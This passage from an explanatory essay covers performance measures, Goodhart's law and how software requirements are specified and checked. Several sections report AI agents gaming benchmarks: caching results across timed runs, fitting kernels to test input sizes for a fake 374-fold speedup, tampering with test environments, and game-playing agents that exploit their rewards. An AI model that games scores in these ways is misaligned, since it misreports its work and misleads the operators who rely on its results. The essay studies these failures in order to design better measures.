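| Improved single-threaded program | 1 | 110 | 15 |

The simple program beat all four systems at finding components and three of them at PageRank. To improve the PageRank program, McSherry and colleagues kept the data in memory and stored the links in a better order, which took 179 seconds of preparation. For finding components, they changed the algorithm. The systems in the table used label propagation, in which nodes repeatedly pass the lowest label they have so far to their neighbours. This method is easy to divide among machines but does more work than others, and McSherry and colleagues argue that it scales well largely because of that extra work.

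"Scalability! But at what COST?" proposed a different measure, the "Configuration that Outperforms a Single Thread" (COST), which is the amount of hardware a system needs to beat a competent single-threaded program. For PageRank on the Twitter network, Naiad had a COST of 16 cores and GraphLab a COST of 512, while GraphX did not beat the single thread in any published configuration. The paper also compared two versions of a program for finding components on Naiad. The first needed 10 cores to beat a single thread and the second about 100. The second had a much better speedup curve but took longer on any number of cores.

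The comparison is rough because it sets other people's results on clusters against a laptop's, and McSherry and colleagues concede that it is not always fair. They accuse nobody of cheating, and no AI system was involved. A high COST may also result from useful features, such as security or the ability to keep running when a machine fails. Researchers reported a popular measure and reviewers accepted it, which was enough to make slow software look good.

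One fix is to measure every program against the same one-machine time. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents that speed up scientific code, does this because "slow code scales well". In the invented example, A's 20 seconds could be the baseline for both programs. A's efficiency on 16 machines is then 20/(16 × 15), or 0.083, and B's is 20/(16 × 25), or 0.05. A now scores higher, and adding a delay to B's one-machine run changes neither score.

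### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People usually shorten *Goodhart's law* to the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about AI agents, describes four mechanisms behind it, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had distinguished a year earlier:

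- *Regressional*: the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so the top scorer owes part of its score to something other than the goal. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets the tallest players, who are not necessarily the best.
- *Extremal*: the correlation holds over the ordinary range but breaks down beyond it. Among programs with modest speedups, the higher figure may usually belong to the faster program, while the very highest figures belong to programs that waste the most time on one machine.
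- *Causal*: the measure and the goal go together without the measure causing the goal, so pushing up the measure does nothing for the goal. Good programmers may produce software that is both efficient and quick, but adding a delay to B raises its efficiency without making the report any earlier.
- *Adversarial*: somebody with a different aim manipulates the measure.

Timing noise causes regressional error in software tests, because the program with the best time may simply have had a lucky run. Budanaz and colleagues cite a re-evaluation of four benchmarks in which only 6.11% of the programs labelled fast were significantly faster than the reference program when timed over 30 runs.

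*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a causal example from language model training. Informative answers tend to be long, so an automatic grader may learn to favour length, and a model trained against that grader then writes longer answers that are no better. The paper says its results probably don't cover the adversarial kind, because the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, but it warns that later models might do so.

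Simple trained agents had already found unintended ways to score. In 2016 OpenAI described one that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent circled a lagoon, hit the same targets each time they reappeared, and outscored human players without finishing the race. A year later, researchers at DeepMind wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised its underside without stacking it.

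### What an incomplete objective leaves out

Goodhart's law describes a tendency but not the conditions under which it occurs. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out those conditions for one case, in which the objective omits something the operator values.

In their model, the operator cares about L attributes of the world and wants more of each. The system's proxy includes only J of them, where J is less than L. The possible states of the world s are those where C(s) ≤ 0. C rises with every attribute, so all of them draw on one limited resource. The system changes the world gradually to make the proxy as high as possible, and nobody revises the proxy along the way.

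The first theorem is that if the system settles in some state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the system could lower it a little, spend the freed resource on an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so it would not have settled. The system lowers the omitted attributes because they use a resource that could raise the score, so the argument does not require any hostility towards them.

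The paper's example is a service that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, which represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. With invented starting values, the optimisation might go like this:

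| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout. The true value also rises at first, because the service started with too little revenue and engagement, but it later falls below its starting level. A designer who checked the results midway would have seen no problem with the proxy.

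Here the loss stops when diversity and well-being reach zero. The main theorem concerns unlimited losses, where the true value eventually falls below any given level. Such losses are guaranteed, whatever the operator leaves out, only if the possible states with at least a given value form a *compact* set for every value. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. This condition tends to hold when each attribute yields less and less value for the resource it uses. An omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough, since one that can get only slightly worse can do only slight damage.

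These conditions are substantial, because raising one attribute need not lower another if the two do not compete for anything. But the model also assumes a favourable case for the operator, in which the proxy includes only things the operator wants more of. Speedup does not meet even that standard, as the delay added to B showed.

### Asking coding agents for faster software

Since 2025, researchers have tested Goodhart's law on a large scale, partly by accident, by asking AI coding agents to make real programs faster. To measure the speedup, they need a sample workload, a baseline time and a check that the output is still correct. Weaknesses in each have produced measured speedups that no user would notice.

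*GSO* (2025) is a benchmark of 102 such tasks. An agent succeeds if the program still works correctly and reaches at least 95% of the speedup that a human expert achieved. Shetty and Jain (2025), who help to run the benchmark, used GPT-5 to look for *reward hacking* (gaming a score) in recent models' attempts. It flagged 30% of attempts on average, and 18% of all attempts were hacks that passed the correctness tests. Some programs reused stored answers, some were fitted to the test inputs, and others had lost features or tampered with the test environment. These are an AI model's judgements, although Shetty and Jain had refined its instructions by checking hundreds of cases by hand. Many of the hacks also fell short of the 95% threshold, so they distorted the scores less than the 30% suggests.

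Another benchmark, *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), contains 498 optimisation tasks from nine widely used Python libraries. *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built on GPT-5.1 on 100 of them. The agent had up to five attempts at each task and received its program's running time after each attempt. It came within 5% of the expert's speedup, or beat it, on 62 tasks. A detector then marked 18 of those successes as hacks, and excluding them lowered the total to 44.

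Most of the 18 exploited the fact that the test ran the same job many times and averaged the times. A program could do the work once, keep the result and return it on every later run. Deng and colleagues changed the script to time only the first run and tried again. This time the agent succeeded on 49 tasks, only 3 of them by hacking. The number of real successes barely changed, from 44 to 46, so the loophole had added false successes without displacing many real ones.

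In a standard setup without the repeated timing reports, the same model succeeded on 27 tasks, and the detector rejected only one of those successes. This fits Goodhart's remark about pressure, although the two setups differed in other ways.

The baseline can mislead even if the agent doesn't cheat. KernelBench is a set of 250 problems in writing *kernels*, the small programs that do the calculations on graphics chips. It compares each kernel's speed with that of PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. In *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the best of the seven models tested, GPT-5.5, wrote kernels that appeared to be 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch on average. But the usual comparison runs PyTorch without a faster arithmetic mode that users can turn on with one command. The usual test inputs are also never negative. For a function that replaces negative numbers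 with zero and leaves the rest alone, GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked for the test's input size and returned the input unchanged, for an apparent speedup of 374 times.

With the faster mode switched on and more varied hidden inputs, the average fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so the kernels were slower than the library. The baseline alone affected 21.2% of the problems and the hidden inputs alone affected 11.6%. So more of the apparent gain came from a slow baseline, as with Program B, than from hacks.

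Zhang and colleagues also measured memory, which the original score left out. Of GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28% used more memory than PyTorch, as expected if speed and memory compete. But its kernels used less memory on about 66% of the problems, because a kernel that combines several steps doesn't have to store the intermediate results. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumption of a shared resource therefore holds for some of this work but fails for much of it.

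How often agents game a score varies widely with the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 did so in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another. METR suspected that the rate was higher on the second set because the model could see the entire scoring function, but noted that those tasks may also have been harder.

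More optimisation does not always lead to more reward hacking. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), an automated process repeatedly rewrote the software around an AI agent and selected versions by their grades. On a separate set of kernel tasks, the share of cases with reward hacking fell from 55% for the first agent to 39% and then 32% for later ones. The designers had separated the score that an agent worked towards from the score used to select versions, but the experiment does not show which software changes reduced the hacking.

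It can be unclear whether an agent has done what was asked, because a goal like "faster" is vague. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PERFOPT-Bench*, describe an agent that studied how the tests exercised a program and then reshaped the program to suit them. An operator who will run the same workload every day may be happy with that, since engineers often tune software to a known workload, but one who wanted a program that is faster in general has gained nothing. The code is the same for both operators, so inspecting it alone cannot show whether the agent did the job. The person who sets the task has to say which workloads matter.

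### When is a measure safe enough?

Every measure is imperfect, but arguably most do no harm. Shops pay bonuses on sales and schools select pupils by examination marks, usually without disaster. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats Goodhart's law as a reason not to measure, and the newest benchmarks support it. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 coding agents, most of them built on current models, 32 scientific programs to speed up. It timed each program's main work from start to finish against the original version, and scored it with a private checker that often used larger or newly generated inputs. Of 512 results, 472 were correct, and 346 of those were at least 1.25 times as fast as the original. The programs of the top-scoring agent, which used Claude Sonnet 5.5, were 3.8 times as fast on average.

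The researchers also tested the checker on two of the tasks by submitting eight programs they knew were invalid, and it rejected all eight. This small trial cannot rule out kinds of hacks that nobody thought of. Still, the same request that produced many false gains elsewhere seems to have produced mostly real ones here.

The size of the possible error matters a great deal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model in which the measure is the goal plus an error:

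M = G + ξ

If the error ξ follows a normal distribution, whose extreme values are very rare, Goodhart's law has a very weak effect and selecting for a high M does little harm. If extreme errors are more common than extreme successes (formally, if ξ has a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than G), a higher score goes with a *worse* result among the highest-scoring options.

Code optimisation can involve both kinds of error. Timing noise of a few per cent hardly matters when real improvements are twofold or threefold. But *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports that loopholes in some early runs produced speedups of 374-fold and more than 1,000-fold. An operator who takes the highest score from a large batch will probably get a loophole. One defence is to work out the best possible result. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another kernel benchmark, estimates the shortest time the hardware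 allows for each problem, and its designers inspect any result that appears to beat it.

A measure is also safer when the optimiser has few ways to change it. A system that can only choose between A and B may choose badly because of speedup, but it cannot make the figures any more misleading than they already are. If it can also edit B, it can add the delay. A score that worked for years for comparing finished products may therefore fail as a target for an agent with permission to edit them.

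Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies for attributes that the measure omits. If the system can leave those attributes exactly as they are, a suitably chosen proxy rises only when the true value does. Otherwise, the operator can optimise for whichever attributes currently add the most value per unit of resource, and revise the choice as the balance shifts. In the recommendation example, revenue and engagement are the right targets until all four attributes reach 5. At that point, a small increase in any of them is worth the same, and the operator should stop.

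The guarantee for this second remedy holds only if the changes between revisions are small and the system wastes nothing. It also assumes that the operator can see the true state of the world at each revision. That is hard in the paper's own example, where the designers left out the community's well-being because it was so difficult to measure.

The company with the sales report is in a better position. It could replace speedup with the finishing time on its 16 machines, and have somebody check that the report is still correct. It already owns the machines, it can time each program with a clock, and a poor choice of program would add a few seconds a night.

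## How can a vague requirement be made precise and checked?

Checking whether a nightly sales report is early takes only a clock, but most quality requirements are harder to check. Software engineers have several methods for turning a word such as "scalable" into a statement that can be tested. Finding out whether that statement matches what the operator meant is harder, and researchers have begun to use AI models for this too.

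### The six-part scenario

Len Bass and his colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute, where Weinstock and Goodenough also worked, describe a quality requirement through a single event. Their *quality attribute scenario* has six parts, which arc42, a project that publishes guidance for software architects, lists as follows:

- *Source*: the person or system that causes the event.
- *Stimulus*: the event itself.
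- *Artifact*: the part of the system that the event affects.
- *Environment*: the conditions at the time.
- *Response*: what the system should do.
- *Response measure*: how to tell whether it did so well enough.

In one of arc42's examples, a developer deploys a new version of an application to the computers that serve its users, and the deployment must finish in less than two hours. arc42 considers the full template slow to complete and partly redundant, and recommends a shorter form with a context, a trigger and a list of criteria. Its shorter version of the deployment scenario also adds two criteria: no downtime, and the ability to restore the old version within five minutes. These additions matter more than the format, because a team could have met the original scenario by taking the application offline for an hour and fifty minutes.

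Two of arc42's tips apply to either form. The requirement should state the load under which its threshold applies, as Weinstock and Goodenough also thought, and it should describe what the system does when it misses the threshold.

### Scales, meters and goals

A scenario calls for a measure but gives little help in finding one. Tom Gilb, a consultant, developed a specification language called Planguage for this problem. In *How to Quantify Quality*, Gilb (2005) explains that the writer first defines a *Scale*, which states what to measure and in what units. A *Meter* is a practical method for measuring where a real system falls on the scale. The writer then marks levels on the scale, such as a *Goal* to reach and a *Fail* level to avoid. Qualifiers in square brackets state when, where and for whom each level applies.

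Gilb's main example is "environmentally friendly". His scale is the percentage destruction or reduction of a defined [Thing] in a defined [Place] during a defined [Time Period], caused by defined [Environmental Changes]. One goal is a loss of less than 5% for water in the local community after five years. He only sketches the meter, or method of measurement, which would draw on scientific data where available, opinion surveys, and "admitted intuitive guesses". Gilb accepts this because he separates quantifying from measuring. He points out that a trip to the moon in nine picoseconds is a clear requirement whether or not anybody can time it.

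He also warns against choosing a scale because it is easy. The best scale gives the most direct control over what the people involved need, which speedup did not give the sales company. A suitable scale still needs an exact definition. Modern Analyst's *Specifying Quality Requirements With Planguage* gives the example of a user who times a report until the last line appears, while the developer times it only until the first line appears. They can agree on the number of seconds and still disagree about whether the software is fast enough.

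Another example in Gilb's article shows how a well-formed statement can go wrong. The scale is the percentage of delivered goods, by value, that consumers return for repair or replacement. The goal is 50%, which Gilb explains means 50% or more, so a manufacturer succeeds when customers return at least half of what it sells. Gilb was illustrating qualifiers and presumably did not notice the problem. A colleague would question the number, but an optimiser with no other instruction would make worse goods to meet the goal.

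### Service-level objectives

Companies that run large online services routinely use a similar method. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter from its book on keeping such services reliable, defines a *service-level indicator* as a carefully defined quantitative measure of some aspect of the service. A *service-level objective* is a target value or range for that indicator. The indicator corresponds to Gilb's scale and meter, and the objective to his goal.

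In Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a chapter from a second book on the subject, the recommended indicator is a ratio:

indicator = good events / all events

If the objective is for 99.9% of requests to succeed, a service that receives 3 million requests in four weeks is allowed 3,000 failures. Google calls this allowance the *error budget*. An outage that causes 1,500 failures uses up half of it, and the team uses what remains to help decide when to release new versions. To set the budget, the operator has to replace a vague wish for reliability with a decision about how much unreliability to accept.

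Google prefers such ratios and percentiles to averages, which hide the slowest requests. In one of its examples, a typical request takes about 50 milliseconds, but 5% take 20 times as long. The average shows no change over the day, even though the latency of the slow requests changes significantly. Several thresholds describe the spread better, such as 90% of requests within 100 milliseconds and 99% within 400.

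Google advises engineers to identify what users care about before looking for something to measure. Where they measure also matters. Suppose the objective concerns how many visits to a home page load within 100 milliseconds. The server's log is the easiest source to use, but it misses every request that never reached the server. An automated browser that visits the page regularly catches those failures, but may miss problems that affect only some users. Code inside the page comes closest to measuring what users experience, but takes the most work to build. An engineer who picks the log relies on the domain assumption that the server's records match what visitors experience.

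### A scalable checkout

Take an online shop whose owner has written "the checkout service shall be scalable". The six parts might look like this:

| Part | Checkout service |
|---|---|
| Source | Shoppers |
| Stimulus | The number of concurrent users rises from 1,000 to 20,000 |
| Artifact | The checkout service |
| Environment | Normal operation, in which the owner may add servers |
| Response | The service answers the shoppers' requests |
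| Response measure | It answers 95% of requests within 300 milliseconds, and the cost per request rises by at most 10% |

The owner can state the scalability requirement in one sentence: *From 1,000 to 20,000 concurrent users, the service shall answer 95% of requests within 300 milliseconds, and its cost per request shall rise by at most 10%.* The owner has chosen one of the competing meanings of scalability, growth by adding capacity at a reasonable price.

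Engineers can test this by simulating the shoppers. If each one sends a request every ten seconds, 20,000 of them send 2,000 requests a second, and 1,900 of those must get an answer in time. If a request costs 0.10 cents at the start, it may cost up to 0.11 cents at the end. The shop would then pay 1.1 times as much for each of 20 times as many requests, so its total bill could be 22 times as high. An owner who remembers only "at most 10%" may not expect this, because the limit applies to the cost of each request and not to the total bill.

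### When a refusal counts as an answer

The statement allows an error message to count as an answer. Suppose the service can complete only 800 of the 2,000 requests a second and rejects the other 1,200 with an error message that takes a few milliseconds. All 1,200 count as answered within 300 milliseconds, so the service needs only 700 quick responses among the 800 requests it accepts to reach 1,900, or 95%. It passes the test while refusing 60% of requests. The cost condition doesn't prevent this either, because refusals cost almost nothing and so lower the cost per request.

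The distortion occurs in real services. In *Using load shedding to avoid overload*, an article about his work at Amazon, Yanacek notes that the median response time of a service that rejects 60% of its traffic can look excellent even if the requests it completes are very slow. Amazon's engineers therefore keep failed requests out of their timing figures.

They do not regard the refusals themselves as cheating. An overloaded server that accepts every request slows down until customers' devices stop waiting. Its work for them is then wasted, and many devices try again, which adds to the load. Refusing some requests early, called *load shedding*, lets the server finish the others. One of arc42's example requirements requires a system to shed traffic within three seconds when its error rate passes 5%. Refusing requests can be right in an emergency, but it counts as success under the checkout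 requirement.

Refusing requests can also prevent the growth that the owner asked for. Yanacek describes a service that adds servers when its processors are busy and starts refusing requests at about the same level of activity. The refusals keep the processors from getting busier, so the service adds servers late or never.

Yanacek's remedy is to distinguish *throughput*, all the requests sent to the server each second, from *goodput*, those it handles without errors and fast enough for the customer to use the result. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* similarly recommends timing successful and failed requests separately, and tracking both, since a slow error is even worse than a fast one. *Implementing SLOs* suggests one indicator that closes the loophole, the share of all calls that "completed successfully in < 100 ms", because a refusal counts against the service. It also suggests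 one that leaves the loophole open, the proportion of requests "faster than some threshold", because a quick refusal meets it. In its worked example, Google pairs this looser indicator with a separate objective that 97% of requests succeed, so the service can refuse at most 3% of requests and still meet both objectives.

A better requirement for the shop is *from 1,000 to 20,000 concurrent users, the service shall correctly complete, within 300 milliseconds, at least 95% of the requests shoppers send, and its cost per completed request shall rise by at most 10%.* The service that refuses 60% of requests can now score at most 40%.

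This version has weaknesses too, and each repair suggested here addresses only a problem that somebody has already noticed. The cost limit is relative to the cost at 1,000 users, so a service that wastes money when it is small is allowed to waste more later, just as a slow run on one machine raised Program B's speedup. A limit in cents would fix that. The requirement sets no time limit for the slowest 5% of requests, and these could always come from the customers with the fullest baskets. A second threshold would help limit the delay, and separate figures for large orders would help expose the unfairness. "Correctly" also needs a definition, because Google's worked example counts every response without a server-error code as a success, which would include a page with the wrong total.

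### Does the specification match the intent?

Engineers can look for the unnoticed problems more systematically by testing the specification itself. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that this has become urgent because AI systems write code faster than people can review it. Lahiri uses the title term to mean translating what a user wants into statements that a computer can check. These range from a few tests to a complete specification from which another program generates the code.

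His example is the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one reader expects [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of each number. Another expects [1, 3, 4], with both 2s removed because the number appeared more than once. AI models typically write code for the first reading, and a user who meant the second may not notice.

A *postcondition* is a condition that a program's output must satisfy. Lahiri's postcondition for the second reading requires that every number in the output occurs exactly once in the input, and that every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the output. This rules out [1, 2, 3, 4], since 2 occurs twice in the input. But it allows [1, 1, 3, 4], which still contains a duplicate, because neither requirement limits how often a number may appear in the output.

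Lahiri provides the vocabulary for this fault. A specification is *sound* if it does not reject correct behaviour, and *complete* if it rejects incorrect behaviour. To measure both before anybody has written the program, he uses a set of tests T, each consisting of an input i and its correct output o. A specification S is sound with respect to T if it holds for every pair (i, o). For completeness, the tester replaces each o with altered outputs o′ and counts how many of them S catches:

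completeness = altered outputs that S rejects / all altered outputs

Here is the calculation for a single test with four altered outputs:

| Output for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] | Correct? | Satisfies the postcondition? |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 3, 4] | Yes | Yes |
| [1, 2, 3, 4] | No | No |
| [1, 3] | No | No |
| [1, 3, 5] | No | No |
| [1, 1, 3, 4] | No | Yes |

The postcondition is sound on this test, and its completeness is 3/4. Adding a third condition, that no number may appear twice in the output, raises completeness to 1. But the score depends on which altered outputs the tester thinks of. Without the last row, the original postcondition would also have scored 1. Lahiri acknowledges this difficulty and wants the altered outputs to resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make.

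Experts overlook such faults too. GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the common elements of two lists, in Dafny, a programming language whose tools can prove that code meets its specification. The specification required every element of the output to be in both inputs, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty list satisfies it whatever the inputs are, so a program that always returned an empty list could be proved correct. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" fixed the fault by also requiring every shared element to be in the output. Automated checks found this error, along with three wrong labels and two inconsistent specifications that human reviewers had missed.

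The checks cannot show what a user meant by "remove duplicates". If the user wanted one copy of each number, Lahiri's postcondition is unsound because it rejects the right answer. The information about intent comes from the tests, so somebody who knows the intent has to supply or approve them.

### Asking where programs disagree

Few users will write dozens of tests, so it helps to ask them only about the cases that matter. TiCoder, a system that Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, built for this purpose, works in five steps:

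1. A language model writes several candidate programs for the user's request, and several tests.
2. The system runs every test on every candidate.
3. It picks the test that divides the candidates most evenly.
4. It asks the user whether the test shows what the program should do.
5. It discards the candidates that disagree with the user's answer, then repeats the process or shows the programs that remain.

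If p candidates pass a test and f fail it, the test's score is the smaller number divided by the larger:

score = min(p, f) / max(p, f)

A test scores 0 if all the candidates pass it, because the user's answer would eliminate none of them, and 1 if exactly half pass, because either answer would eliminate half. If every test split the candidates evenly, three answers would narrow eight candidates to one.

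In the paper, one user requests a function that recognises lowercase words "joined with an underscore". Some candidate programs accept "aa_bb_cc" and others reject it, so TiCoder prompts the user to say whether the function should accept it. The user has probably never considered three words, but can answer at once. Without the user's answer, TiCoder ranks programs by how many of the model's own tests they pass. In the paper's illustration, this puts a wrong program first because two of the three tests are also wrong.

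Fakhoury and colleagues tried the method on 15 programmers. Lahiri calls them professional developers, but nine of the 15 came from academia. Each did three short tasks, which involved looking for a correct program among five candidates, and used a different assistant for each task:

| Assistant | Correct evaluations | Mental effort reported (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Shows all five programs | 40% | 45 |
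| First asks for yes or no on two tests | 84% | 28 |
| First asks the user to type the right output for two tests | 64% | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the rise to 64% was not. Participants did not take longer when they used the method. If anything they were faster, though that difference could be due to chance.

Users who have to type the expected answer themselves can get it wrong. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0, and everyone who was shown 0 approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer typed 3. TiCoder then discarded the correct program because its output didn't match the user's answer. Fakhoury and colleagues suspect that people might also have approved 3 if the model had proposed it, and they recommend letting users skip a question.

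The experiment favoured the method in other ways too. The researchers chose the tests in advance so that each exposed one or two faulty programs, and one of the five candidates was always right. They also made sure that participants understood the task, so the study shows that people can recognise the program they want, but not that the questions help them decide what they want. In a larger simulation with four models, the share of tasks where the first program offered was correct rose by about 46 percentage points within five questions, but the simulated user answered from a reference solution and never made a mistake.

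The method also depends on disagreement among the candidates. If they all keep one copy of each duplicate, no test will distinguish them on that point, and the user who wanted both copies gone will never be asked about it. A more consistent model may therefore produce fewer questions about its own habitual misreadings. Lahiri adds that generating enough candidates becomes expensive for long programs.

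### Letting a model write the specification

Tests suit small functions. For larger projects, some companies now promote *spec-driven development*, in which an AI agent turns the operator's request into written requirements and a design before writing the code. These requirements are easier to discuss than code, but Lahiri objects that they are usually still prose, which no computer can check.

Kiro's *Requirements analysis* (2026) describes one attempt to answer that objection in a commercial coding tool. A model translates each requirement into formal logic several times, and an automated reasoning program groups the translations that mean the same thing. If nearly all of them agree, the tool uses the common version. If they are scattered, the tool abandons the translation and the sentence needs rewriting. If two readings dominate, the tool works out a situation in which they differ and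 asks the operator to choose. For instance, "Remove the record" could mean erasing it or hiding it from users while auditors can still see it. This applies TiCoder's idea to sentences, and in both tools a fixed procedure decides when to ask, so the model doesn't have to.

The logic also exposes contradictions. In Kiro's example of an online shop, one rule puts an order on backorder when the item is out of stock, and another forbids backorders altogether. Each rule sounds reasonable, but no program can satisfy both. The reasoning program finds this conflict automatically, performing the check for contradictions that Atlee and colleagues recommended.

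Kiro's developers say the tool's weakest part is its handling of unwritten domain knowledge, such as the fact that nobody can cancel an order before submitting it. Without such facts, the tool reports problems in situations that can't happen. It therefore prompts the model for background assumptions several times and keeps the ones that come up often. This is a reasonable way to find common knowledge, but it might well keep a false assumption that everybody shares, such as "A landed aircraft presses down on both legs". Operators may also let a model answer the tool's questions for them, in which case nobody has checked the result against what the operators intended. The evidence for the tool comes from its developers, whose account gives no error rates.

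*Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues, January 2026) reports a small experiment on whether people prefer a model's rewording of their requirements. In Germany, 26 software students and professionals each wrote five requirements for a new programming environment. GPT-4o reworded all 130, using what the participants had reported about their background and experience. The participants then compared each new version with their own and typically rated it "better" for readability, reasoning, lack of ambiguity and match with their intent, with the smallest gain for intent.

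In 43% of cases, participants said the new version included something important that they had not stated. They found factual or logical errors in seven of the 130 new versions. The ten experienced participants found six of these among their 50 requirements, and the 16 less experienced participants found one among their 80. The model may have made more mistakes with the experienced participants' requirements, or the less experienced participants may have missed some. If they missed some, the people who would benefit most from a rewording are also the least able to check it.

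These findings concern perceived quality. The participants knew that an AI had written the new versions, and nobody built software from either set. A fluent sentence can also introduce a wish that the reader never had but is happy to adopt, which may be helpful or may slightly change the plan without anyone noticing. Approving a sentence is weaker evidence of intent than approving an example, because people who mean different things by "remove duplicates" would still approve the same sentence.

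### The case against more precision

So far, the cure for vagueness has been more detail. Several experienced practitioners think that this can do as much harm as vagueness itself.

Fixing a number too early causes some of the harm. Iasa Global's *You have to measure it to manage it!*, from an association of IT architects, calls this "premature certainty". People invent figures or copy them from marketing material. They may choose an availability of 99.999%, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year, before finding out what it costs. An exact figure may also direct effort at the wrong problem. The article retells a story about the Jefferson Memorial in Washington, where frequent cleaning to remove bird droppings was eroding the stone. The birds came to eat spiders, which came to eat insects, which were attracted by the lights at dusk. The cheap solution was to turn off the lights.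 A target of 80% fewer droppings would have been precise and measurable, but it would have distracted people from the underlying cause.

A vague requirement can be given a number, even a poor one, because a poor number can at least be improved. Gilb's motto for this is "Bad numbers beat good words", which appears in Chalmers' *Adaptation based on Tom Gilb's list*, a university handout. Google also says that a first objective need not be correct and suggests starting with a loose one. Its own engineers had a target for Bigtable, a storage system, that used average speed, which depended heavily on the slowest 5% of requests. The target set off so many alarms that the team missed real problems, so they temporarily relaxed it, turned off the email alerts and used the time to fix the causes.

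This is a good reply as long as somebody revisits the number, but nobody at Comair revisited the limit of 32,000 transactions in 18 years. It also suits monitoring better than optimisation, because a rough figure on an engineer's screen does little damage before the next review, while an AI agent may spend the night rewriting software to meet it.

Gilb holds that all qualities can be expressed in numbers, but Google gives "user delight" as an example of something that is hard to turn into an objective. Glinz (2008), writing in *IEEE Software*, recommends choosing the form of each requirement by the risk and value involved, so that only some get numbers. Gilb also advises against adding more detail than is worthwhile, though when in doubt he would add some.

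Another objection is that a specification precise enough for a machine is simply another program. Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), a blog post by the programmer Gabriella Gonzalez, examines Symphony, a project that OpenAI had presented as an example of software generated from a specification. Symphony's specification contains database fields, formulas and outright code, and it is a sixth as long as the program supplied with it. Gonzalez gave it to the AI agent Claude Code and asked for a version in another programming language. The result had several bugs, and after repairs it still made no progress on a test task, creating an empty code repository. One attempt with one agent proves little about what agents can do, and later ones may well succeed. Her main point, which does not depend on this test, is that people who write a specification to save time will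 leave out the thinking that makes specifications useful.

*A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* rejects the slogan that a detailed enough specification is code, because a specification describes a set of acceptable programs and code is only one of them. A request for a tool that converts miles to kilometres leaves the language, layout and number of decimal places open, but nothing is missing if the customer would be happy with any reasonable choice. On this view, a specification is sufficient when every honest attempt that fits it would satisfy the customer. The honesty condition excludes programs such as a converter that secretly mines cryptocurrency.

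That proviso is important. The first checkout requirement was probably sufficient for a human engineer, who would never think of refusing 60% of customers to meet a speed target. It was not sufficient for an optimiser that considers every program with a passing score. How much an operator has to write down therefore depends on who or what will read it, and precision will not always take a sixth of a program's length, as it did for Symphony.

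The most fundamental objection is that most systems have no coherent full specification to write down. *Specifications Don't Exist* argues this, and it comes from Galois, a company that mathematically proves that software meets its specification. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and the small cores of some operating systems are exceptions. For other systems, engineers find too many partial descriptions that contradict one another. Clients might provide two slides or 7,000 pages, and when asked whether the system should allow some unusual behaviour, they say they have never thought about it.

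Galois spent several years trying to specify the PDF document format, which has an official standard and is used on a billion devices. Programs that open PDFs try to repair faulty files, since users blame the program when a document won't open, and each program repairs them differently. For most files in a large collection, the engineers could not say whether they were good or bad. Their finished specification matched neither what existing programs do nor what anybody agreed they should do. Galois writes that "Even Claude can't tell us what to want," so it expects that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, engineers will quickly verify every compiler and then get stuck.

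Lahiri can cite a system that has produced provably correct parsers for 20 network formats from written standards, but Galois lists parsers as an exception to its argument. His better reply is that intent formalization does not require a full specification. A few tests of the points on which readers are likely to disagree can prevent many errors, and Galois also recommends test cases as partial specifications that are immediately worth the effort.

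The shop can specify speed, completed orders, correct totals and cost, and add a test whenever somebody discovers a new way to fail. It doesn't have to decide what its checkout should do in every case. An agent may still sacrifice whatever the list omits, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The owner can reduce that risk by having an engineer read the agent's changes, even when the service meets every target.

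## What do AI models do when instructions leave something out?

Even careful operators leave some requirements unstated and rely on the reader's common sense to fill them in. Researchers can measure how well this works when the reader is an AI model. Some withhold a requirement on purpose and check whether the model meets it anyway. Others search records of real work for moments when people objected.

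### Sixty requirements, half of them unstated

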